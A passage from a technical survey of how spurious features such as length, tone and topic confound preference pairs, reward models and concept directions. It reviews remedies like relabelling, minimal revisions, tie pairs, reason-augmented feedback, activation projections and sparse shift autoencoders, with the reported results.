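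Stories are one of the better cases. In ten of the 13 tasks with this analysis, removing spurious features brought the full model down to the level of the written criteria or below. For jokes, the full model's score fell from 0.747 to 0.641, while the criteria scored 0.689. Spangher and colleagues reasonably consider these ten results uninformative, because removing a spurious feature also removes any real quality correlated with it. The analysis therefore can't show how much of the full model's advantage on those tasks was legitimate.

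They also caution that controlling for a feature changes what is being measured. A model trained on pairs matched by length and genre may predict which of two equally long horror stories readers will prefer, but it can't predict whether they would have preferred a shorter story, or a comedy.

### Finding differences that nobody listed

A table comparing features of chosen and rejected answers can miss differences that nobody thought to measure. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, and polite phrases were almost equally common in both. Neither feature explains much of the preference, but people may still have chosen answers for some other simple reason that the table doesn't cover.

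Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find such features automatically. It has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the method subtracts one answer's vector from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few features from a larger set, then learns 32 features from these differences. A typical pair uses about four. The sign of each feature shows which answer has more of it.
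2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method keeps it only if the results match the feature's values better than chance.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, while holding the difference in length constant. The length control is optional.

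The first two steps do not use the preference labels. They show which properties vary enough for a model to learn them from the pairs, which is useful to know before paying for labels.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Most contain elicited or synthetic pairs, but one consists of Reddit votes from *SHP-2*. In the Reddit data, an answer's chance of winning was 10 percentage points higher if it offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance, 8 points higher if it was definite and unqualified, and 7 points higher if it was informal. Anyone using these votes to teach a model helpfulness or honesty would have reason to worry about the first two preferences.

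Movva and colleagues also found, using this method, that visitors to LM Arena strongly disliked refusals, even when the other answer was harmful. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the changed data got 46.2% of safety questions right in a standard test, compared with 8.9% before the change and 25% for guessing. Its other abilities did not get noticeably worse. Relabelling is another possible remedy when an audit finds pairs that clearly teach the wrong thing.

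The descriptions still need checking against the pairs. In one dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. People seem to have disliked the irrelevance of these answers, though the description alone suggests hostility to environmentalism. In one example, a request for stylish formal outfits got advice about renting clothes to protect the environment.

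The features also miss a lot. On the Reddit votes, they predicted the preferred answer with an AUC of 0.717, while a reward model given the text reached 0.833. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The company with the 1,000 corrections could therefore use the method to look for differences other than accuracy within its pairs, but would still need its fact-checkers to judge accuracy.

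An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), directly asks a language model for principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and tests how well it reproduces people's choices. On data from Chatbot Arena, choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched people's choices in 57% of the pairs where the principle applied, which was nearly all of them. In another dataset, choosing the answer with a numbered list matched 73% of the time, but the principle applied to only 12% of pairs.

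Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI. They found that 43 of their method's 50 leading features helped predict preferences, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which also missed the preference for unsafe answers. Neither method shows why people chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues point out that different sets of principles may explain the same choices equally well.

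An audit that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for surface features that predict labels and found many related to length and formatting in parts of RewardBench 2. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. Those pairs may have no such features, or they may have some that the search could not express.

### Nuisance, or part of what people value?

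Spangher and colleagues removed features they judged spurious, including short, choppy paragraphs in stories, grammatical slips in academic papers and, for jokes, resemblance to well-known ones. Each of these choices is debatable. Paragraphing affects a story's rhythm, and a reader who has heard a joke before has a good reason not to upvote it. The researchers accept that no statistic can settle such questions, and they recommend recording each decision with the evidence for it so that others can challenge it.

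*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that people preferred longer answers to clinical questions, and that the preferred answers tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. Anyone who wants safe medical advice should therefore treat the length of those answers as a nuisance. It is harder to decide how to treat length in *JudgmentBench* (2026), where the better text was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. *JudgmentBench* had people judge some pairs again after reversing which text was longer, but concluded that this could not separate a bias towards length from real quality. Longer texts may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a text to a different length may change more than its length.

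A sensible aim, taken from *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models on school mathematics, is that length should make no difference between equally correct answers. This does not require a model to ignore length altogether. The paper also cites evidence that existing adjustments for length often go too far and make models worse. In the invented example, subtracting everything that length predicts would penalise many corrections for including the date or qualification that made them true. Comparing pairs with equal accuracy avoids this, but someone has to measure accuracy.

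Tone is often harder to judge than length. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, notes that users may favour longer, more confident or more conversational answers even when the information is no better. The paper says such effects often reflect how people judge, not labelling mistakes, and are difficult to separate from real preferences. Whether to remove them depends on the concept written down in the first step. Warmth is part of the target if the aim is to write letters that people are glad to receive, but a confident tone is a rival explanation for people's choices if the aim is accuracy.

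People may also disagree about style. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues analysed, most people strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Treating lists as a nuisance would ignore the majority's preference, and treating them as a sign of quality would give the 18% worse answers. The researchers instead learned this preference separately for each person, since adapting formatting to each user is fairly harmless. This slightly improved predictions of each person's other choices.

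## Training a reward model on confounded pairs

A reward model trained on confounded pairs can do well on similar pairs and still have learned the wrong thing, as in the worked example. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this for a confound that arises because people with different aims tend to ask different questions. Comparing the two texts of a pair would not reveal this confound.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired chatbot answers. Some contributors asked for help and judged the answers by helpfulness. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and judged them by harmlessness. The type of question therefore reveals which aim the contributor judged by. Other researchers later added synthetic labels for the opposite aim, such as which answer to a provocative question is more helpful, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar combine any question with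 either aim.

The experiment used six training sets of 30,000 pairs. In one, half of the questions came with their usual aim, so the question type gave no information about the aim. In the others, that share rose in steps to 100%. The reward models received the aim as an input, but not the question type.

The study compared three designs, all using the same embeddings from a Llama model. The basic model takes the embedding and the aim as input and outputs a score, much as *Themis* puts the criterion in the prompt. The two-headed model turns the embedding into a shared representation without using the aim, then scores it with one of two small networks, depending on the aim. The adversarial model also has two heads, plus a network that predicts the aim from the shared representation. Training changes the representation to make that prediction fail, which should remove information about the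 type of question.

The table shows percentage accuracy on new pairs. The first three result columns are for questions that came with the unusual aim.

| Training questions with their usual aim | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial | Adversarial, usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 68.4 |

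As the confounding grows, accuracy on the usual combinations rises slightly while accuracy on the unusual ones falls towards chance. Someone who tested only on held-out pairs from the same source would see the last column and think the model was improving.

The better designs help only if the data include some contrary pairs, in which the aim and the type of question don't go together in the usual way. With 3,000 contrary pairs among the 30,000, the adversarial model gains 5.4 points on the unusual combinations, compared with one point for the basic model. However, the labels for the unusual aim were synthetic, and none of the models was very accurate even without confounding. The researchers also knew each person's aim, which natural pairs seldom include.

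Natural pairs probably have similar confounds. If lawyers mostly correct contracts to make them more precise, and other people mostly correct personal emails to make them warmer, the corrections barely show what a lawyer would want from a personal email.

### Length preference, then and now

Length is the most familiar spurious feature in reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 which found that reward models tended to score longer answers higher and that language models trained on preferences became wordy. Developers responded with length penalties, reward models that score length and quality separately, and more carefully balanced data.

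*One Bias After Another* reports a more recent measurement of length bias that holds correctness fixed. For each school mathematics question, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether it was short or long. None of the five reward models tested did so. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than guessing when the correct answer was short, but usually preferred it when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias, choosing the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

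A simple correlation between length and score is harder to interpret. In *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right, but the longest answer won 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. The figures also can't show whether the longer answers were better.

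### Removing one bias can create another

Developers can also correct a reward model after training. *One Bias After Another* averages the activation differences between long and short correct answers and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. It then replaces each activation h with

h − (p · h) p

before the model computes the score. This removes whatever part of the activation lies along p. It narrowed the gap between long and short answers without making the models less accurate on answers of ordinary length. The same method reduced a bias against answers that begin with "I'm not entirely sure". It did not work well for sycophancy, or for a tendency to reward text that resembles a particular language model's style. These biases do not seem to lie along a single direction.

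Correcting only for length can cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a strong reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty caused neither problem.

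Training a model with a length penalty can also make its answers more confident. The penalty makes short answers more probable, and short answers tend to be more confident because they have less room for doubts. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed across a model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is −0.5. If a penalty that depends only on length shortens the average answer by 1, it also raises average confidence by 0.5.

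Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a method has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected it. This holds even if the true quality of every test answer is known, because a language model trained with the corrected reward model will write different answers. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two language models, or to select from their answers, and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers. This can detect that a bias has moved to another feature only if someone measures that feature.

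### Minimal revisions

Another approach is to start with better pairs. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo revise a model's answers to make them clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. Each answer and its revision form a synthetic pair. The team used this method, called CLAIR, to train Llama 3 8B directly on the pairs, without a reward model, but the same pairs could train one.

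The study compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage of tokens that the two texts share, and how many points Llama gained on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. The gains are for the best of 18 checkpoints, so they somewhat overstate how well every method does.

| Pairs | Tokens in common | Gain with the best training objective | Gain with DPO |
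|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision (CLAIR) | 43% | 7.7 | 0.6 |
| Two answers by Llama, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Two answers by other models, ranked by GPT-4 | 18% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama's answer and a new one by GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 2.5 | −5.0 |

The first and last rows are the most informative to compare. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better text in both, so the results differ because it revised the existing answer in one case and wrote a new one in the other. Training Llama with DPO on the pairs of unrelated answers made it considerably worse.

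The advantage over ranking two of Llama's own answers is less secure. It depends on a new training objective that raises the probability of the better text and lowers that of the worse text, whereas DPO only widens the gap between the two probabilities. The lead shrank to 0.6 points on a second set of questions.

The revisions were not very minimal either. One corrected the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three, but also added a remark about Paris being a culinary capital. Llama's answers grew by about 520 characters after training on the revisions, so the method did not prevent wordiness. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to make the answers longer. Because GPT-4 Turbo had worked on every better text and none of the worse ones, a reward model could learn to recognise its style, just as one trained on LAMP could learn to recognise human editing.

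### Changing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* adds rewritten answers to an existing set of about 60,000 pairs. Its method, Crome, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to list five qualities, such as factual accuracy, that should determine how good an answer to a question is. Gemini then rewrites worse answers to improve one quality and better answers to damage one. Each original and its rewrite form a pair that should differ mainly in that quality.

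But rewriting has side effects. A clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore adds tie pairs, most simply by placing two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model should score them equally. The loss for a tie is

−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function. It is smallest when d is zero.

In the worked example, accuracy and length always rose together, so any two weights that added up to 2 fitted the data equally well. An unrelated question separates accuracy from length, because neither text answers it accurately but one is still longer. The tie loss is then smallest when length has a weight of zero, which leaves (2, 0) as the best fit.

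The researchers dropped the added examples that an ordinary reward model already handled well, which left a training set about 3.5 times the original size. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Bradley-Terry models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the original data | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
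| RewardBench, all | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| reWordBench | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

Crome brings no gain on pairs from the original source, as expected if those pairs share the training data's confounds. It does much better on safety and on reWordBench, the altered version of RewardBench.

Every kind of tie pair tested worked better than the rewrites alone. Tie pairs that used unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, rewriting the worse answer to match the better one in quality while keeping its own style worked best. Reward models trained on rewrites from a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, still beat both alternatives on average.

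The tie pairs can be a problem for value-relevant concepts, because some qualities matter whatever the question is. An answer that insults the reader is worse than a polite one even if both are off topic, and labeling them a tie teaches the reward model to ignore the insult. The safety results suggest that this did little damage overall, but someone training for politeness or fairness should probably leave such pairs out.

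The paper also proves a result about how well a learner can recover the true weights. The error depends mainly on the number of relevant qualities and the number of rewrites, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. This is encouraging, since nobody can list all the spurious features, but the proof makes strong assumptions:

- Every feature is either present or absent.
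- True quality depends only on the relevant qualities, singly or in pairs, and most of the possible terms have no effect.
- The learner sees how much better one text is, not just which one won.
- Each rewrite flips exactly one relevant quality and leaves the other relevant ones alone.
- Changing a relevant quality never changes a spurious feature.

The last assumption conflicts with the paper's reason for adding tie pairs, which is that improving one quality often changes others, such as length. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

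### Attaching reasons to preferences

A person's reason for preferring one text can show which difference mattered, without anyone rewriting the texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting short explanations along with people's choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) show one way to use such explanations, though they studied the behaviour of simulated robots rather than text.

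In one example, someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the person prefers the robot to take a large red box over a small blue one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly using colour alone. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may then score the small red one higher.

One method turns a reason for a preference, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where the reward model represents a robot's behaviour. It splits each representation into a part along this direction and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the preference and pushes the remainder to give the two behaviours being compared the same score.

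Both the preferences and the reasons were generated automatically. In one test, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to put it somewhere. After the colours were swapped, a reward model trained on both tasks without reasons was right 60% of the time on the first task and 82% on the second. Training with reasons raised these figures to 82% and 94%. Without the requirement that the remainder be neutral, average accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. When only a quarter of the pairs had a reason, accuracy on the first task was still 78%.

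The colours were reversed between the two tasks, which may be essential for teaching size rather than colour. The direction for "the cube is larger" is only a list of numbers at first, and training determines which features of the behaviour line up with it. If the large cube were red in every task, redness could line up with that direction and fit the data perfectly. The reasons indicate that the two tasks share a criterion, and the reversed colours rule out colour as that criterion. Reasons might work better for text, because a pretrained language model already distinguishes size from colour.

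Requiring the remainder to be neutral also works better when one reason recurs throughout a dataset than when the reasons vary. A looser version requires only that the stated reason explain more of the preference than the remainder does. In a harder visual test with several reasons per task, the looser version was right 79% and 90% of the time on two tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version. Natural edits probably resemble this harder test.

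For natural pairs, the reasons could come from edit comments, commit messages or authors' replies to reviewers. These reasons may be false, unlike the simulated ones, which were all true. For example, one Wikipedia editor wrote "Reword" about an edit that changed facts, and training on that comment would have taught the model to attribute the change to style.

### Naming the differences before judging

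*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model lists the differences between two answers, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial. It turns the material differences into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion, and chooses a winner. Differences in length, style and formatting are immaterial unless the question makes them relevant.

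To create training examples, Chen and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, go through the same steps on existing preference pairs. While writing the criteria, it saw only the list of differences and not the answers, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify a preferred answer. They discarded examples in which the large model's choice differed from the original label or a quotation did not appear in the answer, which left about 109,000 pairs. They trained the smaller model to imitate 50,000 of these, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 that were difficult for it.

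The reward during this last stage was

reward = C · (1/K) · Σ s

The smaller model earns nothing if it picks the wrong winner, however good its reasoning. If it picks the right one, its reward is the average of how well its reasoning matches each point in the large model's evidence for that pair, scored from 0 to 1. For example, if the evidence has four points and the model matches two fully, one by half and misses the fourth, it earns 0.625. Each claim can match only one point, and if the evidence has K points, only the first K claims count, so vague statements and long lists bring no advantage.

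The table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect subtle errors despite an attractive style. The last column shows the percentage of verdicts that were correct but lacked matching evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
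| Verdict and evidence rewards added together | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
| No limit on the number of claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% |
| Claims can match several points | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% |
| Full method | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict improved the model on RewardBench but made it worse on RM-Bench, and nearly doubled the share of correct verdicts that lacked matching evidence. A model can therefore become more accurate on one standard test while relying more on shortcuts. The last column somewhat favours the full method because it was trained to match this kind of evidence. The RM-Bench scores don't depend on the evidence, so they are a fairer test.

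The full method averaged 81.1% on the two benchmarks, compared with 79.6% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored higher on RewardBench (90.4%) but much lower on RM-Bench (67.7%). Chen and colleagues also used their reward model to choose training pairs for a language model. That language model won 47.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, or 42.5% after adjusting for length, both slightly higher than with any other reward model they tried.

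### Who decides which differences count?

All these remedies require a judgment about which differences are legitimate, and a language model usually makes it. GPT-4 Turbo decided what counted as a better answer in CLAIR, and Gemini chose the five qualities in Crome. *RIGHTDIFF* uses written rules, but a model applies them. Only the robot experiments leave the judgment to the person who made the choice, by using that person's reasons, and those people were simulated.

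*RIGHTDIFF* treats wording and style as immaterial by default, so if a patient preferred the gentler of two answers with the same medical advice, its rules would not normally count gentleness as a reason. The large model might then choose the other answer, and the filter would discard the pair because the model's choice differed from the human label. If this happens often, preferences that the rules cannot explain disappear from the data, and the remaining pairs will seem to confirm that people care mostly about substance.

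Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as "human-verified", but people verified only the winner of each pair, and the model wrote the explanation. A correct winner is weak support for the explanation. In the invented example of 1,000 corrected drafts, a model that judged by length but described long answers as "more complete" would pass the same filter in about 72% of the pairs. The check on quotations would not catch this, because the quotations could be genuine.

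Explicit criteria have an advantage because people can read them and object. A company could change the rule on tone before training, which is much easier than finding a bias against warm language inside a finished reward model. It could also ask several people to list the material differences in a few hundred pairs without seeing the model's list. If their lists match one another but not the model's, the rules need changing. If the people disagree with one another, no single list is right for all of them.

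### Matching the remedy to the audit

In the example of the corrected drafts, reweighting was enough to correct for length, but too few pairs separated accuracy from hedging. The company could have a model add or remove hedges without changing the facts, then check a sample by hand and add the results as new pairs. If there are too few pairs of any kind, training on forum votes first may help, though it brings in the voters' biases. Rewriting answers to change only one feature can also show how much bias remains after training.

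| What the audit finds | Remedy to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The target concept and its rival often move in opposite directions | Balance or reweight the pairs, then train as usual | Another feature becomes unbalanced |
| They seldom do, but a rewrite could change one without the other | Rewrites of one quality at a time, with tie pairs | The rewriting has side effects, or a tie hides something people value |
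| Only the preferred texts have a person's or a particular model's work in them | Pairs in which the same person or model worked on both texts | The two texts may differ too little in quality |
| People with different aims produced different kinds of text | Record the aim, use a separate head for each, and collect the unusual combinations | Without contrary pairs, the separate heads do not help |
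| Many pairs have a stated reason | Train on the reasons as well as the choices | The reason is false or too vague |
| The texts differ in many ways that nobody has sorted | List the differences and mark the material ones before judging | The rules dismiss tone or style that people care about |
| A finished reward model favours or penalises length | Remove the length direction from its activations | The bias moves to confidence or another feature |

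## Extracting concept directions from pairs

Researchers can use a concept direction to monitor a concept inside a language model, or to strengthen the concept by adding the direction to the model's activations. Confounded pairs can produce a direction for the wrong concept, just as they can train a reward model to reward the wrong feature. The size of the error depends partly on the extraction method.

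### Average, main axis or classifier

The simplest method, the average activation difference, picks up every concept that tends to change in one direction across the pairs. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, show this with a direction for age in an image generator. When the pairs set phrases like "a young woman" against "an old man", the direction changed people's gender as well as their age. Ekin and Gandelsman had a language model write balanced pairs instead, and averaged the activations of only the words that expressed age. Researchers can't rewrite a revision history to balance it, but they could still restrict the average to the words that an editor changed.

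Another method takes the *first principal component* of the differences, which is the axis along which they vary most. It doesn't require knowing which text has more of the concept, so it also works for unordered pairs. But it doesn't identify which direction along the axis corresponds to more of the concept, so someone has to determine that separately.

The third method trains a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart and uses its weights as the direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares several kinds of classifier. A support vector machine maximizes the gap between the two groups, while logistic regression maximizes the probability of the correct labels.

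In the worked example, every correction raises accuracy by 1, and 80% also raise length by 1. The table gives the cosine between each method's direction and the true accuracy direction, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Length rises in 80% of pairs | Length rises in every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| First principal component of the differences | 0.75 | 0.71 |
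| The same, after subtracting the average difference | 0 | No axis |
| Widest-gap classifier on the differences | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Standard software subtracts the average difference between paired texts before it finds the main axis of variation. If accuracy rises by the same amount in every pair and only the change in length varies, this subtraction removes the accuracy difference, and the method returns a pure length direction. Swapping the two texts in a random half of the pairs avoids this.

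The classifier finds the right direction because the pairs in which length stays the same are the hardest to classify, and the hardest pairs determine where the widest gap lies. Depending on the hardest pairs also makes the classifier fragile. If one user shortened a text by 1 without making it more accurate, the widest-gap direction would turn to (2, −1), and its cosine with the accuracy direction would fall to 0.89. Practical classifiers tolerate some errors, so one pair would usually change the direction less.

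People often train classifiers on whole activations instead of differences, but *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out that logistic regression can miss a concept's direction even without confounding, if another feature varies and its direction is not perpendicular to the concept's. Suppose the cosine between the accuracy and length directions is 0.6. To detect accuracy regardless of length, a classifier needs weights perpendicular to the length direction, which equal 1.25 times the accuracy direction minus 0.75 times the length direction. These weights are ideal for detecting accuracy, but adding them to a model's activations would also make its answers shorter.

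*The Geometry of Truth* uses the average difference as the direction and corrects for overlapping features only when classifying. This method classified about as well as logistic regression, and its directions had more influence on what the model wrote. The average difference is therefore a sensible default for steering as long as the pairs are balanced, while a classifier's weights are better suited to detection.

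### What contrast-consistent search found

Averages and classifiers both need someone to say which text has more of the concept. In 2022, Collin Burns and others proposed contrast-consistent search, which was meant to find what a language model knows without any such labels. It starts from synthetic pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After rescaling the activations to remove most of the difference between the words "yes" and "no", it trains a linear probe to give each text a probability p of being true, by minimising

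loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises probabilities close to 0.5, so 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides knowledge would satisfy these requirements.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies the consistency and confidence conditions of contrast-consistent search equally well. For example, a probe could give the "yes" text 1 and the "no" text 0 when the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, even though its output has nothing to do with truth.

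The proof shows that such probes exist, and the experiments test whether training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the first principal component and a clustering method separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts, but did no better than guessing at whether a review was positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results across probes that differed only in their random starting values, and many of these probes identified the random word perfectly.

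A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". All the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. In a third test, the prompt explained that Alice always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though the other methods mostly did not.

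Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. Contrast-consistent search and the first principal component made the same predictions more often than their accuracies would imply, which suggests that the consistency requirement contributes little. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all their experiments.

The most prominent difference between a draft and its correction could easily be length or formatting, so an unsupervised method applied to natural pairs may well return a direction for one of those. Ordered pairs have a label, but it marks the later or more popular text, not the one with more of the concept of interest.

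### When nine in ten examples share a topic

An October 2026 experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measured how much a confound damages steering. It used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a model has to work a concept into its answers to unrelated requests. The researchers sorted the examples into five topic groups and made two sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group.

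The tested direction is the mean activation for the target concept minus the mean across all concepts, a variant of the average difference. AxBench scores range from 0 to 2 and combine how well an answer expresses the concept, how well it follows the request, and how fluent it is. With the skewed topics, the score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The cosine similarity between the extracted concept direction and the topic direction was 0.849, so the extracted direction mostly represented the topic.

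A projection that removes variation shared with other concepts kept the score at 0.543, and the cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071. Removing the topic direction explicitly, which requires knowing the topics, gave 0.583. The projection therefore recovered most of the loss without anyone having to identify topic as the problem.

The projection needs examples of several other concepts. For any direction w, it compares how far the activations lie from the overall mean along w:

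gain(w) = (mean squared distance for the target concept) − r · (the same for the other concepts, averaged)

Here r is a constant that sets how heavily to penalise shared variation. The method finds the k perpendicular directions with the greatest total gain, and keeps only the part of the original direction that lies within them. If W is the matrix with those k directions as its columns, the result is

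v = W Wᵀ (μ_target − μ_all)

where μ_target is the mean for the target concept and μ_all is the mean of all the concepts' means.

To illustrate the effect of r with invented numbers, suppose the mean squared distance along the concept's own direction is 1.2 for the target and 0.2 for the others, and along the topic direction it is 4.2 for the target and 2 for the others. With r at 1, the gains are 1.0 and 2.2, so a projection onto a single direction would keep the topic and discard the concept. With r at 3, the gains are 0.6 and −1.8, so the projection would keep the concept. The researchers tuned k and r separately for each concept by testing the steered answers. On AxBench, this raised the score for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.61 with fixed settings to 0.78. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.97.

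The method can remove a confound only if the other concepts' examples also vary in it. In the invented log of 1,000 corrected drafts, a human made every correction. If the other examples were all written by machines, human editing would look like part of the target concept, and the projection would keep it. Revision histories could supply suitable comparison groups, since humans make the edits for clarity, neutrality and sourcing. A few groups may be enough, as five to ten other concepts gave most of the improvement on AxBench. But the paper did not test the method on revisions.

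### The sparse shift autoencoder

The projection isolates one concept that someone has already labelled. The sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi and colleagues is meant to find all the concepts that vary in a set of pairs, with no labels. It relies on each pair changing only some of them, and on different pairs changing different combinations. The method works as follows:

1. Run both texts of each pair through a language model and take the final layer's activation at the last token of each. Subtract one from the other to get the difference d.
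2. Encode d as a short list of numbers s, ideally one number for each concept, with s = W_e(d − b_d) + b_e.
3. Rebuild the difference from the list, with d̂ = W_d s + b_d.
4. Adjust the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to make the rebuilding error, ‖d − d̂‖², small on average, while keeping the average sum of the absolute values in s below a limit β.
5. Read the concept directions off the columns of W_d.

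If s contains a 1 for one concept and zeros elsewhere, the third step rebuilds the difference as that concept's column plus the constant b_d. Adding the column to an activation, as in the fifth step, should therefore change only that concept.

Training resets every column to length 1 after each step. Otherwise the autoencoder could satisfy the limit by halving all the numbers in s and doubling the length of the columns, without using fewer concepts.

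Settings of β that reconstruct the differences more closely may separate the concepts less well, so Joshi and colleagues do not choose β by reconstruction error alone. They train the autoencoder from several random starting points at each setting and, among settings with reasonably low error, choose those where the runs agree most. This requires no labels, but the runs can agree on a wrong answer.

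The proof limits how many entries of s are non-zero. That count is hard to optimise, so step 4 limits the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. This difference can matter when concepts usually change together. Suppose the accuracy and length directions are perpendicular, and that 80% of pairs raise accuracy by 1 and length by 0.9 to 1.1, 10% raise only accuracy by 1, and 10% raise only length by 1. These pairs satisfy the variability condition from the worked example. The table compares the true description with one that replaces length with an even blend of accuracy and length.

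| Description | Average number of changes | Average sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and length | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy and the blend | 1.9 | 1.5 |

A limit of 1.8 on the count rules out the blend. A limit of 1.8 on the sum allows both descriptions, and a tighter limit rules out the true one first. The blend has a smaller sum because, in most pairs, one step along it produces nearly the same change as two separate steps. The guarantee in the proof may therefore not apply when the pairs are heavily confounded, even if a few of them separate the concepts.

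### How well it recovers known concepts

Joshi and colleagues test recovery by matching the learned numbers to the known concepts and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The standard sparse autoencoder is GemmaScope, which others had trained on a large collection of single texts. The probe is a linear classifier trained with the labels.

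| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | Standard sparse autoencoder | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Masculine and feminine words | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Words that differ in gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
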